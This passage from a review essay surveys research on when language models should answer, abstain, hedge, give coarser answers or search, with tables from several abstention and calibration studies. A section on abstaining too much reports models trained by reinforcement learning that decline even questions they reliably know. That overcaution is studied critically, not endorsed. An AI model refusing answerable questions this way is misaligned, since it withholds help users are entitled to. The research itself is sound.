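| Tulu 3 8B, released | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 29% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a stricter rule should raise it. Abstention barely changed in Mistral 7B and Qwen3-14B, which had plenty of room to abstain more, unlike a model that already abstains on 93% of questions. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no rule.

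The wording of the instruction affected how often the models abstained more than the threshold did. When Moon told the models to answer only if they were more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain, they abstained on 10% of the questions. They abstained on 35% when the prompt gave "I don't know" as the reply for abstaining and listed the points for each outcome, and on 55% when it set no threshold and only told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could conclude that the models were reckless or cautious, depending on the prompt.

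Some decisions also contradicted each other across five thresholds from 50% to 99%. For example, a model might abstain at 50% but answer the same question at 90%, which no fixed confidence could produce. Such contradictions appeared on an average of 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1% to 40% depending on the model. Stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence, which would explain some of them.

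A soft decision rule could explain others. Moon asked the four released models 100 questions five times each at temperature 1, under the 75% rule. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. A perfectly sharp rule would have given nearly 100%. If OLMo 3 had ignored the question and abstained at random at its overall rate of 66%, all five decisions would have matched about 13% of the time. So its rule seems soft, though far from random.

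### Supplying the probability

Perhaps these models ignore the threshold because they have no usable probability to compare with it. Moon tested this by supplying a probability in the prompt. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated chance that this answer was correct (for example, 70%), and the rule. The model then had to either give the answer or abstain.

When the stated chance is 70%, a model that follows the rule answers if the threshold is 50% and abstains if it is 90%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should therefore lower its probability of answering by 100 percentage points. Across the 12 models, the average drop was only about 4 points, after Moon subtracted the change at stated chances where the threshold shouldn't matter.

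The released OLMo 3 did somewhat better. When the threshold was 50%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated chance of 55%. Raising the threshold to 90% raised that level to 68%, an increase of 13 points instead of 40.

This test is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated chance. All the models responded more to the threshold when the prompt described a quiz without including a real question, with an average change of 18 points. Qwen3-14B's response was 46 points even with a real question, yet its own abstentions in the table hardly depended on the threshold. A model can evidently apply the rule to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own confidence.

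### How many questions to answer

The models were better at choosing which questions to answer than at choosing how many. When the prompt named the reply to use for abstaining, they answered only 7–9% of the questions but got more than 80% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer every question. Picking the same number of questions by highest P(True) gave no clear improvement.

Moon used an external filter that recalibrated each model's P(True) and released only the answers above the threshold. The scores below are per 100 questions, with the error penalty that each threshold implies.

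| Threshold | Coverage, reply named | Coverage, filter | Score, reply named | Score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The filter's advantage was clear at a threshold of 50%, but at 75% it was small enough that it could have been chance. The filter also had the benefit of calibration on marked answers from the same set of questions. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the harder PopQA questions, it released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75%, and only about 52% of those were right. It lost 26 points per 100 questions, while naming the reply gained 2. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the filter to TriviaQA made it too cautious, though it still beat naming the reply by 21 points at a threshold of 50%.

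Moon's conclusions cover short factual questions and models with up to 32 billion parameters. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, although they too scored below zero at the 75% threshold.

### Other ways to state the stakes

Larger models don't always respond to the stakes either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how many points a wrong answer would lose, from 0.1 to 100. These penalties imply thresholds from 9% to 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty.

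GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on that test was 67%, while a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. The researchers then themselves applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this cut GPT-5-mini's average loss from 0.54 to 0.09, on a scale that divides the points by 1 plus the penalty. The filter reduced the losses of all ten models, but none scored above zero, the score for declining everything, because their stated confidence was too high.

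The prompt may have contributed to the low abstention. It listed "ABSTAIN" as a reply worth 0 points, but then included the instruction "provide your best answer". Adding an instruction to use confidence in deciding whether to abstain made little difference, but this second version still included the request for a best answer. Kalai and colleagues' rule has no such request, which could be one reason their models responded to the threshold and these didn't.

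Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that a reward for abstaining has more effect than a penalty for errors. In the prompt, they told the model the score for each outcome and asked it to rate its confidence. The table shows four sets of scores they gave GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with the threshold each implies. When the model abstained, they also required its best guess, so they could count how many wrong and right answers it had withheld.

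| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty a hundredfold should have stopped nearly all the answers, but it changed almost nothing. Increasing the reward for abstaining a hundredfold had an effect, but the model still gave two-thirds of its right answers, even though any answer forfeited at least 39 points. The model seems to have treated the reward as encouragement to abstain rather than using its size to calculate whether to answer. Moon similarly suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention matters more than how large the reward is.

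The full version of the prompt adds five principles about honesty and evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the highest-ranked ones, so that both methods answered the same share of questions. They scored each method by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers given and subtracting 1, so abstaining at random scores 0 on average. Compared with ranking, the full prompt improved the score by an average of 29% across three models, but most of the gain came from Llama 3 8B, where the score rose from 0.28 to 0.49. For GPT-5 mini it fell from 0.48 to 0.44.

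A bare instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects across models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. Under a 75% rule, the bare instruction works better for GPT-5 mini than the full I-CALM prompt. The model's answers were 78% right with the bare instruction, compared with about 65% with the full prompt, so it would gain about 3 points per 100 questions instead of losing about 24. With a penalty of 1, the two prompts score the same. Each prompt sets its own level of caution, which suits the user largely by chance.

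*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with four options. In two settings, a wrong answer loses four or eight times as many points as a right answer gains, and two other settings reverse the ratio. If refusing scores 0, the implied thresholds are 80% and 89% in the strict settings, and 20% and 11% in the generous ones. Refusing can't help in the generous settings, because even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximize their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

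### Labels taken from a single answer

Fine-tuning can make a model abstain without any instruction. In R-Tuning, a widely used method, researchers first test the model on questions with known answers. They build a training example from each question, keeping the correct answer if the model got it right and replacing it with "I don't know" if the model got it wrong. They then fine-tune the model on these examples.

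This works well for facts that the model always or never gets right, but the labels for half-known facts depend on luck. If the researchers sample one answer to a question with a recall rate of 0.5, the example is as likely to teach the model to answer as to decline, so two questions that the model knows equally well can easily end up with opposite labels.

Under a 75% rule, the model should decline both, so half of the labels for such questions are wrong. The share of wrong labels is higher just below the threshold. The model should also decline questions with a recall rate of 70%, but 70% of their labels will be "answer". For the invented model described earlier, whose chances of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 31% of the labels would contradict the 75% rule. For the sharp model, with chances of 98% and 2%, only 2% would.

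Random labels don't necessarily ruin the training, though. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on labels that were just as random, and the model learned the probability from the proportion of each label. With enough half-known questions, a model trained by R-Tuning should learn to put about 50% on "I don't know" for each of them. At temperature 0, it would then answer whenever it estimated its chance of being right at more than 50%. So single-answer labels need more data to average out the noise, and they build in a threshold of about 50%, whatever the user needs.

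Sampling several answers per question gives better labels. In *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the recall rates to sort questions into known, uncertain and unknown, with a cut-off on each side of the uncertain group. They train the model to decline only the unknown questions. On uncertain questions, they train it towards the correct answer and away from its own wrong answers, hoping to make its recall of half-known facts more reliable. This idea has some support from Gekhman and colleagues, who found that training on MaybeKnown facts improved accuracy on similar facts.

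On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B answered 37.4% of the questions correctly when a prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". Ordinary abstention fine-tuning reduced this to 28.0%, because the model also declined questions it could have answered. With Li and colleagues' method, the model answered 37.3% correctly and made more correct refusals than it did with the prompt. But Mistral 7B's correct answers fell from 50.8% with the prompt to 31.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 24.4% with Li and colleagues' method.

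The choice of lower cut-off makes a large difference. After training, Llama 2 got 42.7% of the questions right with a cut-off of 0.5, 37.3% with 0.7, and only 15.7% with 0.9. This steep fall suggests that many of its facts lie in the middle zone, because the cut-off would hardly matter if most recall rates were near 0 or 1.

### Removing the gray zone

Another approach is to remove doubtful questions from the training data. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, find these questions by looking at the model's activations. They start with 10,000 TriviaQA questions and record whether the model answers each one correctly. They then train a probe to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, using the activations x at the last token of the question. The probe learns weights w and a constant b, which define a flat surface, w·x + b = 0, with the questions it predicts the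 model will get right on one side and the rest on the other. A question's distance from this surface is

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The probe's predictions are usually correct far from the surface, but its AUROC is below 0.6, hardly better than chance, on the tenth of the questions closest to it. An and colleagues call this region the gray zone. They measure the distance for a new set of questions and fine-tune the model on only the farthest quarter. The model learns to answer the questions on the side where the probe predicts a correct answer and to say "I don't know" to the others.

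The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right with how well it declines those it got wrong. The strict version of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no filtering | 75.0 | 58.7 |
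| R-Tuning, strict version | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |

The order is what one would expect if doubtful labels do harm, but the differences are small. A model trained only on the most doubtful quarter scored about 4 points below one trained on the least doubtful, so the noise seems to largely average out. Discarding too much also hurts. Keeping only the farthest 6% of the questions lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1. In a second version, An and colleagues took the activations after the model's answer instead of before it. That version scored 75.6 on TriviaQA, slightly below strict R-Tuning.

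The gray zone differs from the middle zone because a question can lie near the probe's decision surface for either of two reasons. The model may recall the answer only some of the time, or it may recall the answer reliably while the probe fails to detect this. Strict R-Tuning removes the partly recalled facts, while the distance filter removes both kinds. Measuring recall rates for the questions near the surface would show how much the two zones overlap.

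With either filter, the model gets no training on the questions the filter removes, which are the ones where the user's threshold matters most. The scoring hides this problem because it sorts each test question by a single answer from the original model. A half-known fact therefore gets its label by chance in the test too, and a model that correctly declines to answer under a 75% rule may lose credit.

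The mixture of training examples also affects how cautious a model is. An and colleagues kept the total at 20,000 examples and found that a larger share of questions with answers raised the number of both right answers and hallucinations. A developer could adjust this share to control the threshold crudely, but would have to retrain the model for each setting.

### Training on stated thresholds

A more direct method is to put the threshold in the training prompts and use it to set the labels. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 7B this way on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the training target was an answer if the original model's recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. For a question at 70%, the target was therefore an answer at the 50% threshold and "I don't know" at the 90% threshold. A second run used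 four thresholds. The table shows the share of 1,000 test questions each model answered. A dash marks thresholds Moon didn't test, and an asterisk marks thresholds used in that model's training.

| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64%* | 68% |
| 40% | – | 54% | 47% |
| 50% | 31%* | 27%* | 36% |
| 60% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
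| 75% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0%* | 0%* | 1% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. It was also far too cautious at 75%, where it withheld about 95% of the correct answers with recalibrated confidence above 75%. Only 3% of the training examples at the 90% threshold had an answer as their target, so training on them mostly taught the model to decline.

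Training on four thresholds cut reversals from 14.6% of the questions to 0.1%. The model also scored above zero at thresholds of 40% and 60%, which it had not seen in training. But at 75% it scored about the same as a model that always declines, while the external filter gained 3.6 points per 100 questions. The model also failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at the new thresholds matched the filter's decisions at the same threshold no better than those at a neighboring one.

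The model's learned behavior depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from about 6% to 93%. When the prompt stated the rule as a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points, the model answered 39%, 40% and 43% of the questions, so it answered slightly more often as the penalty for errors increased. Training on prompts with more varied wording would be an obvious thing to try.

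The training also probably didn't teach OLMo 3 about its own knowledge. A version trained on another model's labels chose which questions to answer just as well, so both versions had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were more encouraging, though they come from a single run on 500 questions. After training on two thresholds, it scored 8.8 points per 100 questions at the 75% threshold, up from −5.4 before, and its own labels worked better than another model's.

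Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence, and having a program compare that number with the threshold, failed for a different reason. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers, so a threshold could only release almost all of their answers or almost none.

### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels for what the model knows. The model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the model learns to guess. TruthRL, a method from 2025, instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards imply a threshold of 50%.

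This reward treats all abstentions alike, whether the model could have answered or not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust it using the other replies to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. The method starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates this with the five answers. That gives an 89% probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is

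0.5 × (2 × 0.89 − 1) ≈ 0.39

If four answers are right and one is wrong, the same formula gives −0.39, so the model loses points for declining a question it usually gets right. The method in effect estimates the recall rate during training and uses it to score each abstention.

The reward for an answer also depends on the model's confidence c, measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The reward is 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² for a right answer and −1 − 0.5c² for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets about −1.41 at 90% confidence and about −1.05 at 30%.

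Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B and ran TruthRL themselves. The model received five retrieved Wikipedia passages with each question, so the results reflect both how well it reads and what it remembers. The table gives figures per 100 questions from Natural Questions. The last two columns give scores for penalties of 1 and 3, calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
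|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27 | 37 | 36 | −9 | −82 |
| R-Tuning | 22 | 14 | 64 | 8 | −20 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 49 | 50 | 0 | −1 | −102 |
| TruthRL | 34 | 19 | 47 | 14 | −24 |
| CalibraRL | 27 | 12 | 61 | 14 | −10 |

The reward determined the model's behavior much more reliably than instructions did. When the reward was either 1 or 0, the model answered every question. When it could abstain for 0 points, it declined nearly half of them. CalibraRL made fewer errors than TruthRL but also gave fewer right answers, and with a penalty of 1 the two scored the same. Averaged over three tests, both scored about 22 points on Llama 3, while on Qwen2.5-7B CalibraRL scored 21 and TruthRL 15. CalibraRL also reduced the calibration error of the token probabilities by 31% on average.

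With a penalty of 3, every method in the table scores worse than declining all the questions. This isn't surprising, since TruthRL teaches a threshold of 50% and CalibraRL one only slightly higher. Training a model to follow a 75% threshold requires a reward of −3 for a wrong answer. On the easier TriviaQA questions, where both methods were right on more than 75% of their answers, CalibraRL would score 16 points and TruthRL 12.

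A developer could train a separate model for each penalty, or a single model with the penalty in the prompt. According to Moon's summary, Mohamadi, Wang and Li tried both in 2025. Models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, while the model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Terven and colleagues' models also responded little to the threshold in their prompts. So reinforcement learning can give a model a fixed level of caution, but it hasn't yet produced one whose caution users can reliably adjust.

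### Abstaining too much

All of these methods lose some right answers. In the table above, TruthRL has 31 fewer wrong answers than the model that always guesses, but also 15 fewer right ones. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the model would sometimes have been right about the half-known facts it declines. The loss is excessive only when the model declines facts that it would nearly always get right. A researcher can't distinguish the two cases by the total number of right answers, and would have to measure recall rates before training and then count abstentions on the questions with rates near 1.

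Reinforcement learning can produce a model that always abstains, as Che and colleagues reported in 2026. Part of the explanation is that training compares the model's replies to each question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If a question has a recall rate of 50%, answering it loses 1 point on average, so training makes abstention more likely. This may spread to other questions, including ones the model knows well. Once all the replies to a question are abstentions, they have the same score, and comparing them gives no signal for changing the model's behavior.

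The training signal weakens well before a model abstains every time. If a model abstains on a question 95% of the time, a group of eight replies includes at least one answer about a third of the time. At 99%, this falls to 8%. A model that always answers is easier to correct, because its replies to half-known questions still include both right and wrong answers, which training can compare.

CalibraRL's penalty for needless abstention doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the answers in the group. When the model abstains in every reply, the method gives each reply a reward of zero, even if the model knows the fact perfectly. Developers can at least detect the problem early by tracking coverage on questions that the model always got right before training. The hallucination rate keeps falling as the model stops answering, so it would not reveal the problem.

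## Replies between a full answer and abstention

Under the 75% rule, a model should reply "I don't know" whether its chance of being right is 63% or 2%. In the first case it has something useful to say, and a person would usually find a way to say it. Someone who thinks that a bridge opened in 1964, but isn't sure, has at least four choices besides stating the year or giving up:

- A *hedged answer* gives the year with a warning, such as "probably 1964".
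- A *coarser answer* says less and is more likely to be right, such as "the 1960s".
- A *short list* names a few candidates, such as "1964 or 1965".
- A *deferred answer* comes only after a search or longer thinking.

### A threshold for every option

The same scoring works for these replies once each has a value. In the table, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the model is 70% sure of 1964. The values of the in-between replies are invented. A right decade is worth less than a right year, and a wrong answer does less harm if the warning makes the user check it. The search subtracts 0.2 points whether or not it works.

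| Reply | If right | If wrong | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1964" | 1 | −3 | 70% | −0.20 |
| "The 1960s" | 0.4 | −3 | 95% | 0.23 |
| "1964 or 1965" | 0.6 | −3 | 90% | 0.24 |
| "Probably 1964" | 0.7 | −0.5 | 70% | 0.34 |
| Search, then answer | 0.8 | −3.2 | 95% | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | – | 0 |

Stating the year outright is the only choice that does worse than abstaining.

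Each option adds a threshold. Answering directly with probability p of being right earns 4p − 3, and searching earns 0.6 whatever p is, so the model should answer directly only when p is above 0.9. More generally, if a search costs c and leads to a right answer with probability r, the model should answer directly when

p > r − c/(1 + L)

With L = 9, the same search gives a threshold of 93%, because its cost matters less when errors are more expensive.

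A search with so small a penalty and such high reliability beats every other reply when the model's confidence in the year is below 90%, so the model would never need to hedge or abstain. Without a search tool, and leaving lists aside, it needs three thresholds. It should state the year above 89%, hedge between 61% and 89%, and give the decade below 61% if it is 95% sure of the decade. If its confidence in the decade falls below 88%, the decade isn't worth giving. That threshold is higher than the 75% for a year because a right decade earns fewer points than a right year, while a wrong one loses just as many.

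Hedging helps some models much more than others. The three invented models answered or abstained under the 75% rule, but they could also hedge at the values in the table. The sharp model with accurate confidence would still score 55 per 100 questions, because its chances of being right are all 98% or 2%. The graded model would hedge whenever its chance is between 42% and 89%, and its score would rise from 12.5 to 22. The sharp model with 60% confidence in everything would hedge every answer, and its score would rise from 0 to about 22.

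### Wording that matches internal confidence

Yona and colleagues argue for hedging in general. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count as one. Their goal is *faithful uncertainty*, which means that the wording is less confident the more likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. By this standard, answering the rodeo question with a plain "Idaho" would be unfaithful, because three of eight replies named another state.

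Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because a model needs access only to its own state and not to the truth. That seems right, but it limits what hedges can do. A model that has firmly stored a false fact will state it without a hedge and still be faithful. They call these cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to better training data and larger models.

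They also write that the trade-off between avoiding errors and giving useful answers "dissolves" once models can hedge. This is too strong, because a hedged error still does some harm. Hedging lowers the threshold for answering, but with the values in the table, a hedged answer still loses points whenever its chance of being right is below 42%.

Current models hedge rather crudely. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether phrases such as "I think" stand for a stable level of confidence, even if it isn't the level a person would mean. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and measured confidence in each sentence as the share of extra sampled replies that didn't contradict it. They averaged this confidence for each phrase and used the average to predict confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.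 For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on the same dataset and 26 on a different one.

Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently from one dataset to another, but mainly because the rankings included unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. A user can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

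Training can improve this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, and rewarded scores that matched the agreement among the model's own samples. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and training gives extra weight to good replies when this prediction is accurate. A second model then rewrites the replies to turn the scores into hedges. The table shows averages over ten tests for Qwen3-8B before this rewriting. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and a lower Brier score means agreement among samples is a better guide to the truth.

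| Method | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Special prompt | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With the model's self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

With the special prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, both lower than the small trained model. That model was trained on only 2,000 PopQA questions, while the tests included mathematics and science. Its faithfulness was still 0.83 after the rewriting step.

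The fine-tuning row uses a method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which reports that the method preserves performance. On this wider range of tests, it made Qwen3-8B more faithful but lowered its accuracy and worsened its Brier score. The full method had a similar but milder effect on Llama 3.1 8B, making it more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did (0.84 against 0.77) but giving it a worse Brier score (0.26 against 0.20). A developer who wants hedges to warn of errors therefore has to measure the Brier score as well as faithfulness.

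### What readers make of a hedge

A hedge reduces harm only if the reader understands and acts on it. If users ignored every "probably", the model that hedges everything would score −62, the same as if it had answered every question outright, instead of 22.

Readers disagree about what hedges mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects estimates from several studies, which average about 85% for "very likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely". In one of the studies, from 1982, the middle half of people's estimates for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, so a reader with a 75% threshold might or might not act on the word. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, but people take it to mean 65%. A reader with a 75% threshold who takes it that way would reject an answer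 that the model rates at 80%.

One remedy is to use a small set of expressions with agreed meanings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that people interpret similarly enough for a standard scale. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that models would struggle to use even five levels consistently without training. Another is to state confidence as a number. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%.

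Showing uncertainty in more detail isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment where marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between things in the answer made people check outside sources less. The hedge in the first table helps because the user checks the answer, so a display that discourages checking could remove most of that benefit.

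A warning on every reply doesn't tell the user which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues accept this and reply that faithful hedges must vary from answer to answer. They also respond to the complaint that users prefer decisive answers, arguing that a model can flag a single date or line of code and state the rest plainly. Both replies depend on discrimination, the model's ability to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so neither helps a model with 60% confidence in everything.

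In some uses, a hedged or coarser reply is worth little or nothing, which leaves answering or abstaining. A program that fills in a date field needs a date, and "probably safe" is a poor answer to whether two drugs can be taken together. Deferring still works in these cases because it ends in a plain answer, and a system can also treat a hedge as a signal to pass the question to a person.

### Saying less to be right more often

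The usual way of grading short answers gives no credit for naming only the correct decade. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces a test of 12,452 questions that accepts answers at several levels of detail. For a question about where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, for example, it accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. The paper also introduces a procedure for producing coarser answers, in which the model answers several times and then states what the answers have in common. ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958 for an economist's birth, so the combined answer would be "1958", which is correct.

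Accepting coarser replies raised the accuracy of ordinary answers from two PaLM 2 models by only about 5 percentage points, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong. It raised the accuracy of combined answers by nearly 20 points. When answers correct at any level of detail were counted, accuracy stayed roughly constant as subjects became more obscure, while accuracy at the finest level fell steeply. The researchers conclude that models have coarse knowledge even of very rare subjects. They acknowledge that some of this may be guesswork, since anyone could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of a person with a Russian-sounding name.

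The researchers also compared combined answers with prompts that allowed "I don't know". For the smaller model, both approaches cut wrong answers from 50% to around 36%. The model abstained on up to 20% of questions with the prompts, but on only 7% with combined answers, which also gave four times as many correct coarse answers. Combining answers was therefore more useful, but more than a third of the replies were still wrong, so either approach would score far below zero at a penalty of 3.

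A later method adds an explicit threshold and works on longer texts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a reply into individual claims and ask the model how confident it is in each. For every claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions. The method keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, so "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in 1897". If no version meets it, the method deletes the claim.

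They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other topics. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, the method lowered the error rate by 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions, averaged over different amounts of information kept. It also made fewer errors than the 2024 procedure when both kept the same amount of information. Putting the threshold in the prompt and leaving the rest to the model didn't produce a useful trade-off, just as models have trouble with stated thresholds for abstention.

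These results depend on how one measures information. Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows the possibilities in Wikidata, on a logarithmic scale. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the coarser claim keeps about 70% of the information, though it would be much less useful to someone who needs to know the city.

A direct test of usefulness gave mixed results. AI judges compared 100 pairs of original and coarser replies without knowing which was which, and preferred the coarser reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the coarser reply in 3. A stronger model makes fewer errors for coarser replies to remove, so the loss of detail is more likely to outweigh the benefit. The threshold can also be far too strict. When asked why a friend hadn't replied to messages,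 one model at a 90% threshold wrote that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

Short lists have had less attention. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to give a fixed number of distinct candidates and rewards it for each correct one. When a question has a single right answer, the model is rewarded if any candidate is right. This teaches it to produce good alternatives, but not to recognize when one answer would be enough, since wrong candidates carry no penalty. An abstention rule has to give longer lists less credit. For the rodeo question, "Idaho or Wyoming" covers seven of the eight replies. If those shares reflect the true odds, the list is worth giving at a penalty of 3 only if the user values a list containing the right answer at more than 43% of the right answer alone.

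### Deciding when to search

The simplest policy, searching for every question, wastes effort on facts the model already knows and can introduce errors. In *KBM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured recall rates from 30 samples per question and compared answers with and without search results. Search mostly helped when the recall rate was below 80%. Above that, it mostly made no difference or did harm, since search can't improve answers that are already right every time.

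They then trained a small model to predict whether a question's recall rate was above 90%, and searched only when it predicted otherwise. Across 11 datasets, this avoided 32.5% of the searches and lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 78.8%. Searching for the same number of questions, chosen at random, gave an accuracy of 74.7%. With the values in the first table, avoiding those searches would save about 6.5 points per 100 questions, and the drop in accuracy would lose about 1.6.

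Commercial models decide for themselves whether to search, and they differ in how often they do. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT searched for 14% and Claude for 83%, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the news questions (20%) and answered 38 of those correctly, but it often abstained when it could have searched.

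Some of this apparent self-knowledge came from clues in the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the common-knowledge questions. Without such clues, the two best models' score for handling news questions fell from about 0.84 to 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1. The test also used only facts that the models almost certainly knew or almost certainly didn't, so it left out the facts in between, where the decision is hardest.

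Search can also make abstention worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly decline an unanswerable question on their own, but search and attempt an answer when given a search tool. Thinking longer avoids noisy search results, but it mostly helps with facts the model has already stored.

The formula for when to search includes the model's confidence, the reliability of the search and the penalty for searching. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take all three into account. Seven open models could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert whose accuracy and fees were stated in the prompt. A wrong answer scored 0, so the best policy was to consult whenever confidence was below the expert's accuracy minus the fees.

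All seven models consulted the expert more when their confidence was lower, but they largely ignored the expert's accuracy and fee. When consultation was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6 points. At the highest fee, even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of the model's own, yet the models still consulted on 21% to 94% of the questions. Difficulty comparing numbers doesn't fully explain these choices. In a separate task with the accuracies and costs given, the models chose the better action 59–69% of the time, and 83–99.7% of the time when the prompt supplied both expected scores.

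Fine-tuning three of the models reduced the points they lost through poor choices by 59% to 87%. But it also made them less consistent across cases where consulting had the same expected score with a different mix of accuracy and fees.

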